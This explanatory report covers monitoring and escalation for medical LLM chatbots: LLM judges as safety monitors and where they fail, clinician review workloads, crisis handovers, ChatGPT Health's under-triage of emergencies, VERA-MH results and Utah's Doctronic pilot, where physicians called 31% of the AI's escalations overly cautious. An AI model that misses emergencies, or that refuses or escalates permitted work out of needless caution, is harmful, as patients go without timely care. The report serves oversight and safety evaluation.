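Systems need continuous monitoring after release because that is when they are first used on enough patients for rare harms to show up, and when conditions start to drift from those in the trial. Another reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that errors by LLM judges can affect the decision to deploy a system.

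Some changes are deliberate, such as the new model introduced halfway through the Boston pilot, and others are accidental. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult until staff corrected it. People also change how they use a system. In the earlier Kenyan study, most clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved over time, but those who ignored the most warnings began leaving more unresolved again towards the end.

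A hospital that relies on staff to report problems will miss most of them. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks of that study. Over its main period, the physician panel's ratings imply treatment errors in more than half of visits to clinicians without AI Consult, though many of those errors will have done no harm.

A hospital therefore has to look for errors by having clinicians regularly review a random sample of cases, plus extra cases from high-risk groups. An LLM judge can help by screening the remaining cases and flagging some for clinicians to check. The hospital also needs to find out what happened to the patients afterwards, which usually means phoning them or linking records from other clinics.

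Monitoring has no built-in comparison group. If treatment failures fell from 2.0% to 1.7% after release, a milder flu season might be the reason. While the benefit remains uncertain, a hospital can keep a comparison group by randomly choosing a small number of clinicians to work without the system.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the study. A hospital that deploys a system can give a similar board the same role and agree beforehand which events should trigger a pause.

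### What regulators require

Some medical AI systems do not need a regulator's permission. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial still needed research approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* cites three authorities to argue for continuous, large-scale evaluation. The first is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has published final guidance on change-control plans, in which manufacturers set out in advance how they will update a device and test each update. The review describes ongoing evaluation under this guidance as mandatory, but FDA guidance documents are recommendations.

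The review also says that the EU AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk, with strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act classified only some medical AI as high-risk, chiefly medical devices that need an outside assessment and systems that triage emergency patients. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The third authority, the World Health Organization, warns about invented information and about people relying too heavily on automated advice.

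The requirements described in the review do not specify when an LLM judge's verdict counts as evidence of safety. The reviewers present MedJUDGE as the first guidance on evaluating medical judges for deployment, so they evidently knew of no official rules. A developer who plans to submit judge scores to a regulator should ask early what other evidence it will want.

### The cost of delay

These studies take time, and patients may suffer in the meantime. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* adds that many frontline workers in the region have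 brief training and no experienced colleague to consult. For their patients, the alternative to an imperfect AI system is often a clinician who works alone and makes many mistakes.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart problem in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such cases are the best argument against delaying deployment, but one case can't show how often the program helps or misleads clinicians.

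The trial's adjusted estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. As a rough projection over Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would mean about 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. If the central estimate is right, a year's delay would do substantial harm, even though most treatment failures are far less serious than a death.

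However, a trial can still give some clinicians the system immediately, as Penda did when it gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians. Withholding it from the other half for the trial's 12 weeks would affect about 46,000 visits across the network and, by the same estimate, cause about 230 additional treatment failures. Where an organisation can't train all its staff at once, some have to wait anyway, and randomising the order adds little delay.

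Releasing an ineffective system has costs too, especially where money is short. The Nigerian health workers changed more than half their prescriptions and ordered extra tests, but the treating physicians saw little or no improvement. A clinic that introduced the same tool without a study would have paid for those tests while its staff reported that care had improved.

The case for early release is hardest to assess for people who can't reach a clinician, because the studies in Kenya, Nigeria and Boston don't show what happens when a patient has only the chatbot. The Kenyan and Nigerian systems advised trained health workers, and every patient in the Boston study had a doctor's appointment booked.

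## When a case must go to a clinician

No hospital can have clinicians read every conversation with a chatbot it has released, so someone has to decide which ones they see. Escalation, which means passing a case from an automated system to a qualified human, happens in two situations. During testing and monitoring, an LLM judge passes a doubtful verdict to a clinician, who usually reads the conversation after it has ended and can do so the next day. In live use, a chatbot hands a patient over to a person who can help, and the handover may be urgent, for example if the patient has chest pain.

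### What should trigger a review

A hospital can send a conversation to a clinician for several reasons besides a judge's verdict that it is harmful.

| Trigger | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The judge passes an answer but is only 60% sure | Errors the judge is sure about |
| Disagreement | One judge says safe, another says unsafe | Errors the judges share |
| Severity of the topic | The patient mentions suicidal thoughts | Dangers the patient only hints at |
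| Untested patient group | The judge grades Hausa, but clinicians have checked it only in English | Groups nobody thought to list |

Reviewing every conversation on a rare, dangerous topic takes little clinician time. OpenAI estimated that 1 in 2,000 ChatGPT messages shows signs of suicide risk. If the same share of conversations did, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would have 50 to review. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take just over eight hours.

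Groups on which the judge hasn't been tested can require many more clinician reviews. If 2% of 100,000 daily conversations are in Hausa, clinicians who know the language would have to read 2,000 a day. Their verdicts would also supply the labels needed to validate the judge in Hausa, after which most of the reviews could stop.

Disagreement between judges helps show which of them is too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians rated 90 responses for this purpose. The researchers deliberately included many that one judge had called unsafe and another safe. But they could not measure the judge's sensitivity with review sets built around its labels, because physicians considered too few of those responses unsafe. The researchers therefore added 72 responses with a higher share of unsafe ones.

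### Why confidence isn't enough

A developer can prompt an LLM judge for a confidence score, or read the probability the model assigned to its verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a rule that accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger judge. A hospital could send the uncertain cases to a clinician instead. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate among accepted verdicts but leaves more cases to review.

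The rule depends on the judge being well calibrated, meaning that its verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A well-calibrated judge that passes 97,000 conversations a day with 99.9% confidence will still be wrong about roughly 97 of them.

Judges can also be overconfident. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges and clinical specialists compared the same pairs of answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool, but reported more lopsided wins and ranked the other tools differently. Pooling the judges' results didn't help, as the rank correlation between the pooled judges and the specialists was −0.067, where 0 means no relationship.

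A judge's errors are most dangerous when its confidence is high. A judge that has learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will probably pass, with high confidence, an answer that recommends the combination, and a rule that escalates only uncertain verdicts will not send that answer to a clinician. A second model may not help, because judges often make the same confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which passing one judge's uncertain cases to other models saved money but barely beat the best single judge. Judges may also give no sign of uncertainty; the two best in Philipp and colleagues' study never abstained.

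Developers can look for confident mistakes by giving a judge answers that experts have graded as failing. *CLExEval* (2026) does this with 142 answers and counts how many the judge scores at 0.75 or more out of 1. The judge is also given the correct diagnosis, so missing information can't explain a high score.

### How many clinicians the reviews take

Suppose a judge flags 3% of 100,000 conversations a day, leaving clinicians 3,000 to review. At four minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or about 33 clinicians reading for six hours every day of the week. Four minutes may be optimistic, since the physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study needed ten minutes to score one summary. At that speed, the 3,000 reviews would take 500 hours.

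The score at which the judge flags a conversation affects both the workload and how many harmful answers the judge misses. The following figures are invented and assume that 100 of the 100,000 conversations contain a harmful answer.

| Conversations flagged | Harmful ones flagged | Harmful ones missed | Clinician hours a day | Hours per additional harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 0.7 |
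| 3,000 | 80 | 20 | 200 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 8 | 667 | 39 |
| 30,000 | 98 | 2 | 2,000 | 222 |

Clinicians can find half the harms in little time because the judge gives its highest scores to the most obvious ones. Increasing the number of flags from 3,000 to 10,000 adds another 12 harms, but each of those takes 39 clinician hours to find. That much time might be justified for a fatal drug interaction but not for a missing follow-up date, so it makes sense to set a lower flagging threshold for conversations on dangerous topics.

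A hospital with too few clinicians to review every conversation its threshold flags will miss more cases than the table shows. If it flags 3,000 conversations but its clinicians have time to read only 1,800, the other 1,200 go unread. Sorting the queue by risk at least ensures that clinicians read the most worrying ones first.

If clinicians review a conversation the next day, they can correct harmful advice only by contacting the patient. Holding replies until a clinician has read them would prevent more harm but delay thousands of harmless answers.

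### Reading some conversations that nobody flagged

Clinicians who read only flagged conversations can't learn which harms the judge missed. In the example with 3,000 flags, they would see 2,920 false alarms a day and none of the 20 harmful conversations that the judge passed. A developer who adjusted the judge using only their verdicts would probably make it more lenient, since nearly every correction would say that a flagged answer was fine.

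Clinicians therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Reading 300 a day would take 20 hours, and they would find a harmful one only about once every 16 days, because 20 of the 97,000 unflagged conversations are harmful.

The sample is much better at catching a new, common failure. If an update made the chatbot give bad advice in 1% of conversations and the judge passed all of it, the first day's 300 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. As in testing, the hospital can sample high-risk topics or patient groups more heavily and weight the results.

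### When reviewers miss the harm too

A clinician's review helps only if the clinician notices the problem. If a judge has 80% sensitivity and reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful conversations they read, the whole process has a sensitivity of 56%. In the example, 44 of the 100 harmful conversations would get through each day instead of 20.

Reviewers may trust an automated verdict too much (automation bias). This may be why the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the omissions planted in AI-drafted replies, though they might have left out the same facts when writing their own. Clinicians can also dismiss sound warnings, as some did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

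None of these studies measured how much a judge's verdict influences the clinician who checks it, or whether reviewers miss more at the end of a shift. There is good reason to worry about both. If 33 clinicians shared 3,000 flags a day, each would read about 90 conversations and find two or three harmful ones, so a clinician who approved all 90 without reading them would be right 97% of the time.

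The most direct protection is for the clinician to read the conversation and record a decision before seeing the judge's verdict. The clinician can still change the decision afterward, but the hospital keeps both versions and can check whether the changes were improvements. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, the physicians saw only the case and the response, not the judges' labels or the model's name. They could also answer that they couldn't judge or needed more context.

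Hiding the verdict doesn't help much if reviewers know that every conversation in the queue has a flag. The hospital can mix in unflagged conversations and a few with planted errors. If 30 of the 3,000 conversations reviewed each day contained a planted error, the hospital would have 420 after two weeks, enough to compare how many errors reviewers catch in their first and last hours.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked their clinicians for drift during a study of 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently. After every 30 conversations, the researchers calculated the clinicians' agreement and gave them general feedback. Cumulative chance-corrected agreement hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.78 and then 0.77, but the researchers note that they can't tell whether it would have fallen further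 without the feedback. The clinicians also had only 10 to 20 conversations to rate at a time, far fewer than a daily queue of 90.

### Handing a patient to a human

Suppose a man messages his clinic's booking chatbot at two in the morning to cancel next week's appointment because he "won't need it after tonight". Handing him over safely to a clinician takes five steps.

1. The chatbot recognises the possible danger and asks him directly whether he is thinking about suicide.
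2. If he is, it gives him the number of a crisis line that works in his country, urges him to be with someone he trusts, and encourages him to move away from anything he might use to hurt himself.
3. It connects him to a qualified person, who receives the conversation so that he doesn't have to explain everything again.
4. The system treats the handover as complete only when that person has spoken to him. If he doesn't answer, the staff follow an agreed plan, such as calling back or sending emergency services.
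5. The clinic records how long this took and whether he reached care.

A weakness at any step can cancel the benefit of the others. If each of the first four steps succeeds for 90% of the people who reach it, staff will speak to only 66% of those in danger. The record lets the clinic find out which step failed for the rest.

Handovers also need a different staffing plan from reviews. Fifty suicidal conversations a day is about one every half hour. If each takes a clinician half an hour, having only one clinician would still leave some people waiting, because people in crisis don't arrive at regular intervals. A standard formula for queues with random arrivals gives the share who would have to wait.

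| Clinicians on duty, day and night | People who have to wait |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 2% |

With only one, the queue would keep growing. The formula assumes that crises are equally likely at any hour, so a service that gets more at night would need more staff then.

### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

A study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, found that the tool had serious problems recognising emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the study in February 2026, less than seven weeks after the tool's launch (NDTV, *ChatGPT Health under-assesses emergencies, big study warns of safety risks*). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 different conditions (American Academy of Family Physicians, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). Three physicians had independently decided how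 urgent each case was.

ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases, but it did well with cases of intermediate urgency. Medical Economics reports that it also correctly handled textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It had more trouble with less obvious emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

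The tool's suicide warning was unreliable too. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner for 988, the US crisis line, when someone describes thoughts of self-harm. Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests* reports that it sometimes showed the referral in lower-risk cases and failed to show it when a person discussed suicidal thoughts. A clinic that relied on such a banner to alert staff would get false alarms and miss people in danger.

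The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so the 52% is based on few distinct emergencies. The cases were also written descriptions, which can make a system look better than it would with real patients who leave out symptoms. OpenAI may have improved the tool since its first weeks, but showing that would take a new test.

### VERA-MH and the limits of testing the text

VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, tests chatbots in conversations about suicide. In the current version (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*), a language model plays 100 simulated users with different levels of risk, and a judge answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation. The questions cover whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, responded supportively and respected the limits of an AI system. Testing one company's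 model costs about $220.

When Bentley and colleagues validated an earlier version, simulated users talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The judge, GPT-4o, found no conversation in which the chatbot dangerously failed to detect a risk. But in 45 of the 90 conversations the chatbot didn't properly check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 50 it made a potentially harmful mistake in guiding the user to human care.

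| Main failure in guiding the user to human care | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Didn't offer mental health resources and encourage contact with a trusted person | 21 |
| Didn't give a specific, valid 24-hour crisis service | 11 |
| Didn't stress emergency help and address barriers when the risk was immediate | 10 |
| Didn't encourage the user to be with someone when the risk was immediate | 7 |
| Didn't encourage the user to find a safe place or move away from means of suicide when the risk was immediate | 1 |

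The chatbots' main weakness in this test was therefore what they did after noticing a risk. The figure of 50 may be somewhat too high, because when GPT-4o and the clinicians differed on this question, GPT-4o was more often the stricter. The clinicians also disagreed with one another on 34% of their comparisons for this question, so part of the problem is that experts don't fully agree on what a good handover looks like. All three chatbots now have successors.

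Across all five areas, the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus slightly more than individual clinicians agreed with one another (0.81 compared with 0.77). But the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm. A service that escalated only the conversations its judge rated dangerous would miss some that clinicians would want to see.

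The test probably also underrepresents people who only hint at their distress. The researchers told each simulated user how open to be about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. The current version is only in English, and its simulated users mainly reflect people in the United States.

VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's text. Belli and colleagues deliberately exclude pop-ups and anything staff do outside the conversation. A chatbot could get the highest rating by giving the right crisis number even if the user never called it or nobody answered. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test, in which no alerts reached parents, came closer to testing the whole handover, though OpenAI disputes the result. None of these evaluations follows a person until a clinician has made contact, so a service has to test that part itself, for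 example by having staff play patients at different times of day.

### Mandatory physician review in Utah

In a Utah trial, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to process renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled drugs, regardless of its confidence. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

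Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients can also have a free video visit with a physician if the AI doesn't clear their request. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah, according to Healthesystems.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians agreed with 69% of its escalations for clinical reasons and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would reduce unnecessary reviews but could also let through some renewals that need a physician.

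When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased upward, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but renewals that the first physician approved did not get a second opinion. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

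In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more AI pilots in the state, by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

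Published accounts differ on when Doctronic can reduce the reviews. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports a first phase of 250 patients, whereas Medical Economics reports 250 renewal decisions in each class of drugs. Under the 250-patient rule, a class that made up 2% of requests might get only about five reviews before the system began renewing those drugs on its own. Even if 250 reviews found no harmful decisions, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

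For the second phase, Stanford FSI says physicians review the next 1,000 patients' cases afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If 1% of renewals were wrong, 1,000 reviews would include about ten of them, but a 10% sample of those 1,000 would have a 37% chance of including none.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report each month how often physicians agree with both its approvals and its refusals. This makes mistakes among the approvals harder to overlook. But Doctronic has to report harm to a patient only if it learns of the harm. A patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug and goes to a hospital unconnected to Doctronic may never appear in the figures.
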